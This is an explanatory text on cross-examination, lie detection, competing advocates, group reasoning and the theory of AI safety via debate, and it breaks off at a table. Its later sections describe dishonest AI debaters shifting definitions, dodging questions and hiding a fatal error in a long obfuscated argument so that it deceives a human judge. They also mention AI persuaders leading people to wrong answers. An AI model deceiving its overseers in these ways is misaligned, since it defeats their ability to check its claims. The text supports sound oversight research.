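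Two experiments give little support for the idea that watching a cross-examination helps a jury even if the answers get worse. In the first, 128 people watched testimony from accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses. Some of the eyewitnesses had been told, after identifying a suspect, that they had picked the right person. Under cross-examination, most of the eyewitnesses admitted that this might have influenced some of what they recalled. Viewers who saw these admissions were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. In the second experiment, adults judging whether children were lying were right 49% of the time after ordinary questioning and 52% after cross-examination.

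*Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* found that children gave in to barristers' challenges less often when a registered intermediary, a specialist in communication, helped them. This protects honest children, but it might also help a coached child keep to a lie. Brown and Lamb (2025), in *Children as Witnesses*, argue that anyone judging the reliability of a child's testimony must consider the interviewer's contribution as well as the child's.

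### Questions that hide the wanted answer

A leading question reveals the answer the questioner wants, so a witness who is tired, frightened or eager to please can give it. Dana's detective asks questions whose best answer depends on evidence Dana can't see, so a truthful memory helps her answer but wanting to please doesn't.

In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) had 82 Swedish police trainees interview 82 mock suspects, some lying and some honest. Trainees who had learned to use evidence strategically judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, while untrained trainees judged 56.1% correctly. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. If the trainees were equally accurate with liars and honest suspects, a trained interviewer's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 and an untrained interviewer's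 about 1.3.

Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, are sceptical of nearly every method of lie detection, but they conclude that the best general advice for interviewers is to let the suspect give a free account, then disclose the evidence late and gradually. They warn that experiments can exaggerate accuracy when each participant judges many statements and learns what is typical of the set. Hartwig and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem because it had as many trainees as suspects.

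An accuracy of 85% is still too low to justify convicting anyone. If one suspect in ten were lying, and the trained interviewers were equally accurate with liars and honest suspects, about 61% of the people they judged to be liars would be honest. The mock suspects also had far less to lose than real ones. The technique needs independent evidence, which many cases lack, and it works best on suspects who don't expect it. A guilty Dana who had read about it might mention the charger immediately, or refuse to answer. Lawyers have less room for surprise in court, because prosecutors in many countries must show their evidence to the defence before trial.

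With this method, incorrect evidence can make an honest person look like a liar. If the door log had recorded the wrong card, an innocent Dana would have contradicted it. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* examined how police interviewers react when a suspect correctly says that a witness statement is mistaken. Eleven of the 50 interviewers followed up the suspect's claim, 35 reacted neutrally and four dismissed it. More experienced interviewers, and those with full interview training, were less likely to follow it up.

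### Details that someone could check

The psychologists Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij developed another method, the verifiability approach, for cases in which the interviewer has no evidence yet. A liar wants to give plenty of detail, because detail sounds honest, but fears that someone will check it. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* calls this the liar's dilemma. The safest way out is to offer details that nobody can check, such as having been alone in the kitchen. If a suspect claims to have been on the number 25 bus, the police can look for the driver, other passengers and perhaps camera footage. The interviewer counts the checkable details and treats a low number as a sign of lying.

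Brennen and Magnussen describe a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons that supports half of the theory. Honest people gave more verifiable details than liars did, but liars gave no more unverifiable details than honest people. *Verbal Lie Detection* puts the difference in verifiable details at 0.42 standard deviations. If the counts for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify about 58% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On these figures, the method is much weaker than the strategic use of evidence, though the figures for the two methods come from very different kinds of test.

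Most of the studies were too small, and the method's originators co-authored many of the ones with the largest effects. Brennen and Magnussen add that nobody had shown that the method works in real investigations. It can also fail honest people who have little to offer, such as someone who really was alone in the kitchen.

An advantage of the verifiability approach is that it does not depend on surprise. Interviewers can say at the start that they will look for details they can check, and according to *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, telling people this makes the method more accurate. An honest person can respond by mentioning a receipt or a phone call, while a liar has to risk being caught or use true details from another occasion.

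### One AI model questioning another

Early work on questioning AI systems looked for contradictions. *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) used one language model, the examiner, to question another about one of its claims. Suppose the second model states that a novelist was born in 1912. The examiner might ask when her first book came out and how old she was then. Answers of 1930 and 25 would imply that she was born around 1905, so at least one of the statements must be false. After several rounds, the examiner judges whether the original claim is probably correct. The method substantially improved the detection of factual errors in question answering.

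Cross-examining a model works to the extent that its false claims conflict with the rest of what it says. A model that guessed the birth year may well contradict itself, but one that learned a complete set of wrong dates from a bad biography can answer every question consistently. An examiner that relies only on the answers has no outside evidence like Dana's door log. If it could look up the publication date and withhold it until the second model had committed to an answer, it would be closer to the detective and could also catch consistent errors. The wording of its questions would matter too, because a model that gives way whenever someone challenges it would abandon right answers as well as wrong ones, as the children did.

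### Questioning an earlier copy

Both sides in a debate may be able to avoid simple contradictions. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a dishonest debater might avoid being caught, using people in place of AI systems. The debaters argued over physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. When the debaters could write freely, the dishonest one often dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject, and even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

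Making debaters break their arguments into small claims exposed another problem: they could shift the meaning of a word. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks either count, the debater can say that "between" includes 5, which makes the primes 2, 3 and 5 in the first range and 5 and 7 in the second. If the opponent attacks the addition, the debater can say that the ranges do not overlap.

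An opponent could ask for a definition of an ambiguous term. In one argument from the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air trapped inside it and sometimes didn't. But explaining every ambiguous term in those debates would have taken more text than the judge could read.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed a rule that lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of which claim later came under attack, so it cannot choose a definition to avoid that attack. The debater questions the copy outside the main debate and shows the judge only the relevant answers.

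| What the earlier copy answers | What the honest debater attacks |
|---|---|
| Both ranges include 5 | The addition, which counts 5 twice |
| Only one range includes 5 | The count for the other range, which is one too high |
| Different copies give different answers | The inconsistency |

Like the copy, Dana has to answer before she knows how the questioner will use her answer. Police can get a similar effect by interviewing two suspects separately. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reviews research in which lying pairs agreed with each other less than honest pairs did when asked unexpected questions, such as where things stood in a room. Judgements based on this difference were right 60% to 80% of the time. When pairs could anticipate the questions, most of the studies found no difference, since liars had agreed on their answers beforehand. Copies of an AI debater could likewise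 give matching answers about anything the debater had settled before saving them, so the questions have to cover details it had not prepared.

The OpenAI team could not copy its human debaters, so when a debater gave an answer the opponent had not expected, the two could return to the earlier round, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. This relied on both acting in good faith. The team also designed a version in which each debater has a partner waiting outside the room, but had not tested it. It reported that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems.

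Honest debaters could lose under this rule too. Two copies of an honest debater may answer a sufficiently obscure question differently, so a judge who punishes every inconsistency would reward the side that asks the most confusing questions. The judge therefore has to decide whether a difference matters to the argument. Training might also go badly, because the rule rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies, and the team suspected that this game has no stable solution. Even when the rule works, it only forces the dishonest debater to commit to one version of the argument, and the honest debater still has to find the false step in it.

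## Opposing advocates and group argument among people

An opponent can help listeners, even without asking questions, by presenting evidence that the other side left out. In the disclosure games, a lone speaker had reason to reveal everything only if listeners assumed that anything withheld was unfavorable. Most listeners were too trusting to assume this, but a well-informed opponent can make up for that.

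### How an opponent can replace a sceptical listener

Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about the condition in which the tenant left a flat, which an adjudicator will grade from 1 (wrecked) to 5 (spotless). The higher the grade, the more of the deposit the tenant gets back. Both parties have dated photographs that prove the true grade, and the adjudicator assumes a 3 until one of them shows otherwise.

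If only the tenant may speak, the tenant shows the photographs when the flat's grade is 4 or 5 and keeps quiet when it is 1 or 2, so the adjudicator returns too much money for a badly kept flat. If the landlord may speak too, the landlord shows the photographs when the grade is 1 or 2. An estimate above the true grade costs the landlord money and one below it costs the tenant money, so one of them always gains by correcting a mistake. The adjudicator therefore gets every grade right, even without inferring anything from a party's silence.

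In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985, published as an article in 1986), Milgrom and Roberts worked out when this argument holds. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, the full truth is revealed if, whatever it is, at least one speaker wants it known. That speaker must also know the truth and be able to prove it easily, and the listener must be able to follow the proof.

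Competition between speakers does not guarantee that the truth comes out. Two cigarette makers may compete for every smoker, but neither gains by proving that smoking causes cancer. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed listener unless the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. A sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition, because such a listener assumes the worst about whatever a single speaker withholds, which gives that speaker a reason to disclose it.

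Opponents may not need to prove the whole truth. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) found that surprisingly little has to be provable when the listener knows that the speakers want different decisions. For example, the landlord may be unable to prove that the flat was a 2, but one photograph of a smashed window could refute the tenant's claim that it was a 5.

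### When competition reveals less

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which rivalry keeps customers ignorant. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Half of all patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either publish a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work for them, or publish nothing. The table shows the share of all patients who buy a company's drug.

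| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes its test |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company publishes its test | 20% | 34% |

A company that publishes alone wins the 20% of patients whom its drug suits but loses the remaining undemanding patients to its rival. Each company therefore does better by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, and each sells to 25% of patients. If they colluded, both would publish, each would sell to 34%, and patients would be better informed.

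The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would willingly publish its rival's failures. The landlord and tenant were already in this position, since both had photographs of the same flat. Competition is a weaker safeguard when speakers can talk only about themselves.

When evidence is costly to present, facing an opponent can also discourage a party from disclosing it, a problem that Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) analyse in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. Suppose a company has evidence that would raise a judge's estimate from 50 to 70, and preparing it costs the equivalent of 15 points. Without an opponent, the company gains 20 points by disclosing, so it does. If an opponent has separate evidence on the same question, the company expects that evidence to move the judge towards the truth, which the company believes is about 70. If it expects the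 opponent's evidence to close half the gap on average, its own disclosure gains only 10 points, less than the cost, so it stays silent.

An opponent gives the judge more evidence, but the company may then disclose less of its own. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can end up worse off overall, even when the two sides want opposite verdicts. Penalties for hiding evidence reverse the effect on disclosure, so each speaker reveals more when there is another speaker. In 2015, for example, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

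Speakers can also lack the means to contradict each other. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study rivals, such as lobbyists, who commission research for a politician. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the rivals typically reveal everything, but they may not when each has only a few kinds of study to choose from. And Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no speaker can drown out the others with useless messages, which fails when a company answers a request for documents with a million irrelevant pages.

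### Competing speakers in the laboratory

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, added a rival speaker to the secret-number game, in which speakers can hide a number from 1 to 5 but cannot misreport it. She ran it in Nottingham with 173 people, mostly undergraduates, for 30 rounds without feedback. Some listeners faced one speaker. Others faced two speakers with separate numbers. These listeners guessed both numbers and named the speaker they preferred. The preferred speaker had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money from the listener's guess.

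| Secret number | Disclosed by a lone speaker | Disclosed by speakers with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Adding a second speaker did not make listeners more skeptical when a number was hidden. They guessed 2.29 on average for a hidden number with one speaker and 2.23 with two, a difference that could be due to chance. Speakers with a rival hid lower numbers, averaging 1.62 instead of 1.85, so listeners overestimated them by more. Listeners still earned more overall with two speakers, because they saw more of the numbers and had to guess less often.

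Competition worked here because listeners almost always preferred a speaker who disclosed to one who didn't, though they didn't work out what the silence meant. Part of their gain came from being able to choose between speakers, and when Sheth excluded that part, the remaining gain was only borderline significant. Neither speaker could reveal the other's number, so they were more like two competing restaurants than a landlord and a tenant in a dispute.

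Wu and Ye (2021), also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, tested speakers with opposite interests in the same fact, using 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and the listener earned money for naming its colour correctly. The first speaker wanted the listener to say red and could choose a perfect detector, a biased one or none. The perfect detector always reported the true colour, while the biased one reported every red ball and a fifth of the blue balls as red. The listener saw the speaker's choice and any report from the detector.

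A lone speaker wins 44% of the time with the biased detector and 30% with the perfect one, just as a drug company seeking approval does best with a lenient test. In the version with an opponent, a second speaker who wanted the listener to say blue saw the first report and could answer with a detector biased the other way. Against a good reply, the first speaker wins only 24% of the time with the biased detector, and so should switch to the perfect one and reveal everything.

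The opponent cut listeners' mistakes from 14% of guesses to 7%. But first speakers did not become fully honest. The biased detector was still their most common choice against an opponent, though they chose it about 48% of the time, down from 66% when alone. About three-quarters of the extra information came from the second speaker's detector, and the rest from greater openness by the first. Second speakers let a biased report of red stand without using any detector 14% of the time. Because of such lapses, first speakers earned about as much from the biased detector as from the perfect one.

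In both experiments, speakers could withhold evidence but couldn't fake it. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, let speakers lie. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and the listener, one of 192 students in Trento, had to guess whether it was positive or negative. Two speakers knew the number. One earned more if the listener guessed positive, and the other if the guess was negative. They could report any number, but a bigger lie cost more.

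Listeners guessed correctly 72.2% of the time when they heard from one speaker and 74.0% when they heard from both, and their earnings did not differ significantly. With two speakers, 95% of guesses were right when both reports had the same sign, but only 49%, no better than chance, were right when the signs conflicted. These figures imply that the reports conflicted in nearly half of the rounds. Total spending on lies roughly doubled because there were two speakers.

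We would expect this result if opponents help by proving things. A speaker who could only contradict the other left the listener with two assertions and no way to choose between them. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Albertazzi and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier experiments in which lying carried no penalty. In two of them, adding a second expert did not improve decisions, while in a third, two experts conveyed more information than one. In another experiment, sellers lied more often when they competed, and buyers became more credulous.

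The Trento speakers reported privately and at the same time. Using a theoretical model, *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that such speakers should report publicly and in turn. The first report then determines how strong a case the second speaker has to make, and both speakers do best by telling the truth. Albertazzi and colleagues had planned a version in which speakers reported in turn, but they lacked the money to run it.

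### Two advocates or one investigator

Legal systems differ in who gathers the evidence. In adversarial systems, common in English-speaking countries, each party gathers and presents its own, while in inquisitorial systems, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation.

Shin argues in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that the adversarial procedure is better than having the arbitrator investigate, even if the arbitrator would, on average, be as well informed as either party. Having two parties search gives two chances of finding evidence instead of one. If neither party produces evidence, the arbitrator can rule against the one who was more likely to have it. That ruling relies on the inference from silence, which people make badly.

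Under different assumptions, neither adversarial nor neutral fact-finding is always better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) reach this result in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* by comparing a court that sees only each side's most favourable evidence with an investigator who averages a neutral sample. Suppose five builders quote £2,000, £2,200, £2,400, £2,600 and £6,000 for a repair. The parties would show the court only the lowest and highest quotes, and a court that split the difference would arrive at £4,000. The investigator would average all five and arrive at £3,040. If the quotes were evenly spread, the two sides' exaggerations would cancel out and both methods would give the same answer.

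Opposing parties may also choose not to testify. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, by Emons and Fluet, models parties who can distort evidence at a cost. In the model, only the favoured side testifies when the evidence is lopsided, and neither does when the case is close, which is when an arbiter might most want to hear from both.

Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four experiments on the two procedures before their own. In the first, Thibaut and colleagues (1972) found that people who expected a defendant to be guilty were less swayed by that expectation when two opposing lawyers presented the facts than when one neutral person did.

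The experiment most relevant to hidden evidence is *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000). Parties in a dispute held information that a decision-maker needed, and a party caught in a falsehood lost its entire payoff. Inquisitorial questioning brought out the decisive fact more often when only one party knew it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some inkling of it. This fits the theory of Milgrom and Roberts, because an opponent who doesn't know what the other side is hiding can't reveal it.

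### Four cards and a lone dissenter

People often argue without a judge and have to persuade one another. Psychologists have studied this with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Which cards must someone turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

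Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The right answer is E and 7, because only those cards could break the rule.

| Card | What might be on the back | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An odd number | Yes |
| K | Any number | No, the rule covers only vowels |
| 4 | A consonant | No, the rule doesn't say that consonants need odd numbers |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

Somebody who sees that the 7 must be turned over can show why with one question: "What if there's an A on the back of the 7?" Anyone who understands the rule has to agree that such a card would break it. A defender of the 4 has no equivalent argument, because nothing on the back of that card could break the rule. Because the decisive argument exists only for the right answer, it has a very high likelihood ratio.

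Moshman and Geil gave the puzzle to 143 American undergraduates in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If each member had a 9% chance of solving it alone and groups adopted any correct answer a member found, only about 40% of the groups would have succeeded. The discussions therefore seem to have produced right answers that no member would have found alone. But the 9% figure is based on only three people who solved it, and if the true rate were 20%, adopting the best member's answer could explain most of the groups' success.

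A group member with the right answer might persuade the others because the argument is good or because people who are right sound sure of themselves. Trouche, Sander and Mercier separated these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). One of their problems was similar to this one. Ann is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Carl. Ann is married and Carl is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Ben is married, he is looking at Carl, and if he isn't, Ann is looking at him. Most people say it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Ben is married.

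In two experiments, people answered alone and then read a written argument against their answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. The most confident people were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In two further experiments, participants solved problems alone and then in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when somebody else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve new problems of the same type, so they had understood the argument rather than merely deferred.

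This is a large truth advantage, but the comparison is uneven, because the people who read arguments for the right answer had got the problem wrong, while those who read arguments for a wrong answer had already solved it. People who have worked out a proof are hard to talk out of their answer, and a listener with no opinion might be easier to mislead.

Newer work has found the same pattern in other settings. Mercier and colleagues reported benefits from group argument in Japan in 2016, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a Western taste for open disagreement. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos collected 500 online group chats about Wason's cards for *DeliData* (2023). In 64% of them, members found a better solution than they had found alone. In 43.8% of the groups that ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it. The study had no control group of people who tried the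 puzzle twice without discussing it, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986 when a correct member can be expected to convince a group. They called such answers demonstrable and gave four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic or the meaning of "if".
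2. The group has enough information to solve the problem.
3. Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
4. Members who are right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Wason's puzzle usually meets all four conditions, but it fails the first if members read the rule differently. Someone who takes it to mean that vowels always go with even numbers and vice versa should turn over all four cards. The dissenter then has to get the group to agree on what the rule means before the argument about the 7 can work.

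Laughlin and Ellis found that on mathematical problems, one correct member was usually enough for a group of five to reach the right answer. On questions where the right answer is harder to demonstrate, such as vocabulary or general knowledge, the correct member generally needs at least one supporter. On matters of judgement, the group tends to adopt the majority's view. The table shows how often a group of five would be right under each pattern if its members form their first opinions independently.

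| Chance that each member starts out right | One correct member is enough | Two are needed | A majority is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 97% | 84% |

When a group needs a majority to settle on an answer, argument does not in itself favor the true one. Because votes count equally whether they are right or wrong, the group does better than its members if most of them start out right and worse if most start out wrong.

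Juries work on questions that only partly meet the conditions. Two jurors may agree on every fact and still differ on what counts as reasonable doubt, and a witness who could settle the matter may never have come forward. In a 1966 study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that about nine in ten juries reached the verdict that a majority had favoured on the first ballot. Most of the jurors had probably formed their first opinion from the same strong evidence, so this doesn't show that they ignored good arguments. But a lone dissenter on a jury has a much harder task than one who can prove the answer to a puzzle about four cards.

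A question with a definite answer can fail the second condition when the evidence is scattered among the group's members. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member knows some facts that the others don't, and only the combined facts identify the best choice. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best choice than groups whose members all had full information.

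The conditions also help explain why AI persuaders could talk people into wrong quiz answers. Someone who doesn't know a trivia fact can't recognise the right answer from the argument alone. On political questions, people may disagree about values as well as facts, so better evidence can settle only part of the dispute.

### Opponents who design a test together

Scientists with opposing theories can make it easier to show which is right by agreeing on what evidence would settle their dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, a term popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the two sides design a study together before they know the results and then publish it jointly. Each side has a reason to object to a test that favours the other, and neither can easily blame the method afterwards.

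Political scientists used this approach in a dispute about corrections. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some students also read a correction that cited the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. The researchers called this a backfire effect. If it were common, accurate corrections would often strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct.

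Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. People generally moved towards the facts, including on issues that divided the parties. An early version of the paper reported a backfire on the Iraq question, but the backfire disappeared when they asked the question in simpler words.

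The two teams had argued about wording, but all four researchers then ran experiments together during the 2016 presidential campaign and published them as *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). They tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and jobs. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably people viewed him.

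Porter and Wood were right that people accept corrections, although this changed less than one might have hoped. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire effects are rare and don't explain why false beliefs last. He suggested that they last because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims.

Joint studies like this one probably succeed more often than they would in a typical scientific dispute, because researchers who agree to them are already willing to find out that they were wrong. The two sides also need to disagree about a prediction that an affordable study can test. Nyhan and Porter's teams disagreed about whether a correction raises or lowers belief in a falsehood.

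## The theory of AI debate and arguments too complex to check

Scientists who design a test together can settle their dispute if the test is practical to run. Many questions people would like to ask a capable AI system have no practical test. For instance, nobody can read every line of a huge program to confirm that it has no hidden fault. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems could narrow a dispute over such a question to a claim small enough for a person to check.

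### The rules of the game

Two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other many times. AlphaZero mastered Go and chess this way. After training, users can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

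Each debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, so the rules don't reward truth directly. Honesty is the best strategy only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This assumes that debate has a truth advantage, and they say only experiments can show whether it does in a given setting. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would not avoid the problem, because the judge has no independent measure of honesty and the two could collect the reward by agreeing on the same lie.

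Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of the answer after any of these statements, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short by making them follow one line of argument instead of covering every advantage of every destination.

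Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one the way a lawyer may have to defend a guilty client. Irving and colleagues hope that trained debaters would both try to tell the truth and compete to find details the other had missed.

### From a large claim to a small one

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules, she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half to dispute next.

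| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Her counts for the two halves must add up to the total she is defending, so if that total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob can keep disputing a false count until only one number is left to check. If Alice had said six, she could have given correct counts throughout, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true claim.

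The judge has checked four additions and one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes 20 rounds. No computer could go through all the numbers up to 2^100 one by one, but a dispute about the primes in that range takes 100 rounds.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, describes which problems a judge can decide with help from persuaders. A judge who can make only quick checks can decide problems in the class P without help. If one persuader can show the judge a proof, the judge can also decide problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. NP is the theoretical limit of consultancy. With two debaters and many rounds, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory,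 however long it took.

Suppose a computer runs for a trillion steps and its whole memory fits on one page. Alice writes down what the page contains at the end and what it contained halfway through. Bob says which half contains a mistake, Alice writes down the page for the middle of that half, and they continue. After 40 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks by comparing the pages before and after it. The judge never has to follow the trillion steps, because each message describes the memory at one moment.

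Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of a trillion steps contains the mistake, and he may have to run them all to find out.

The halving method also fails when chance affects the steps. If Alice is simulating the weather, she can do something similar to paltering by choosing random fluctuations that make each step plausible on its own but the final storm almost impossible.

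### Pixels that the debaters cannot fake

Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not change them, so the pixels were verifiable evidence.

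| Pixels shown | Judge correct with random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar need not name a digit | Honest side wins if the liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the benefit depended on making the liar commit to a digit. A liar who hadn't committed won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could choose pixels to support whichever wrong digit looked most promising. Even when the liar committed, the test was demanding for the honest side, because the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a loss if any of them worked.

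The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 looks like an 8 with a gap on one side, but the honest debater could not show the judge the gap because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest side may be unable to prove that something is absent, even when nobody can fake evidence.

They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel. If Alice said that a pixel was green and Bob knew it wasn't, he could win by revealing it, so if he didn't, that suggested she was right. They found that lying was extremely hard in informal games between people who knew how to play, but they left formal tests for later.

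An honest speaker with no opponent would also choose better pixels than chance, so beating random pixels does not show that the opponent helped. A later version of the digit experiment therefore added consultancy, which has no opponent, and let every method do the same amount of searching for persuasive evidence. It used six sets of images, cut each image into 36 squares and showed the judge four of them. The main measure was how often the AI system's own answer was right.

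When the judge had learned only from random squares, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant became more skilful, because the consultant got better at finding squares that fooled the judge. Accuracy fell by between 3.1% and 22.8%, depending on the images. The accuracy of debate hardly changed as the debaters became more skilful, and at full skill debate was ahead of consultancy by between 4.8% and 22.9%. But debate was never more than 2.9% ahead of a consultant with no skill in choosing squares. When the judge instead trained on evidence that the persuaders had selected, consultancy did about as well as debate.

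This fits Milgrom and Roberts's conclusion that a sophisticated listener may not need competing speakers. But the debaters in this game could not explain anything, so the game is weak evidence about debates in words.

### What the judge and the debaters must be able to do

The judge must be right about the small claim at the end of the debate, which may be possible even if the judge doesn't know the subject. If both debaters agree that every widget has exactly one gasket, the judge can reject the claim that a particular widget has two without knowing what widgets are. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, since a debater might slip in a statement that only appears to follow. Judges may also favour conclusions they already believe, and making the claims smaller doesn't remove a bias that both debaters can exploit.

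The debaters must be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but they probably share blind spots, so Bob may miss Alice's honest mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that both parts of this assumption may be unrealistic.

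The honest debater must also be able to find the winning argument with a reasonable amount of effort. Bob could trace Alice's error to the number 15 because he knew how many primes each range contained. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to dispute.

### One wrong step in a thousand

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem in the physics debates that led to the cross-examination rule. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, so the honest debater has to guess.

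Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and one is wrong. Bob knows her conclusion is false but can't say where the mistake is. If he picks a step at random for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. The rest of the time, the judge sees a correct step and a debater who insists there is an error somewhere else.

A sound argument of 1,000 steps can look the same to the judge. Every step the judge checks is correct, but a dishonest Bob can still insist there is an error somewhere else. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find an error, false arguments can win by being long, but siding with Bob in those cases means that no long argument can win, even if it is sound.

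Checking a few steps of a 1,000-step argument does little to show whether it is sound. If k different steps have passed, the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound argument over one with a single hidden error is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 − k).

| Steps checked, all correct | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the argument is sound, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
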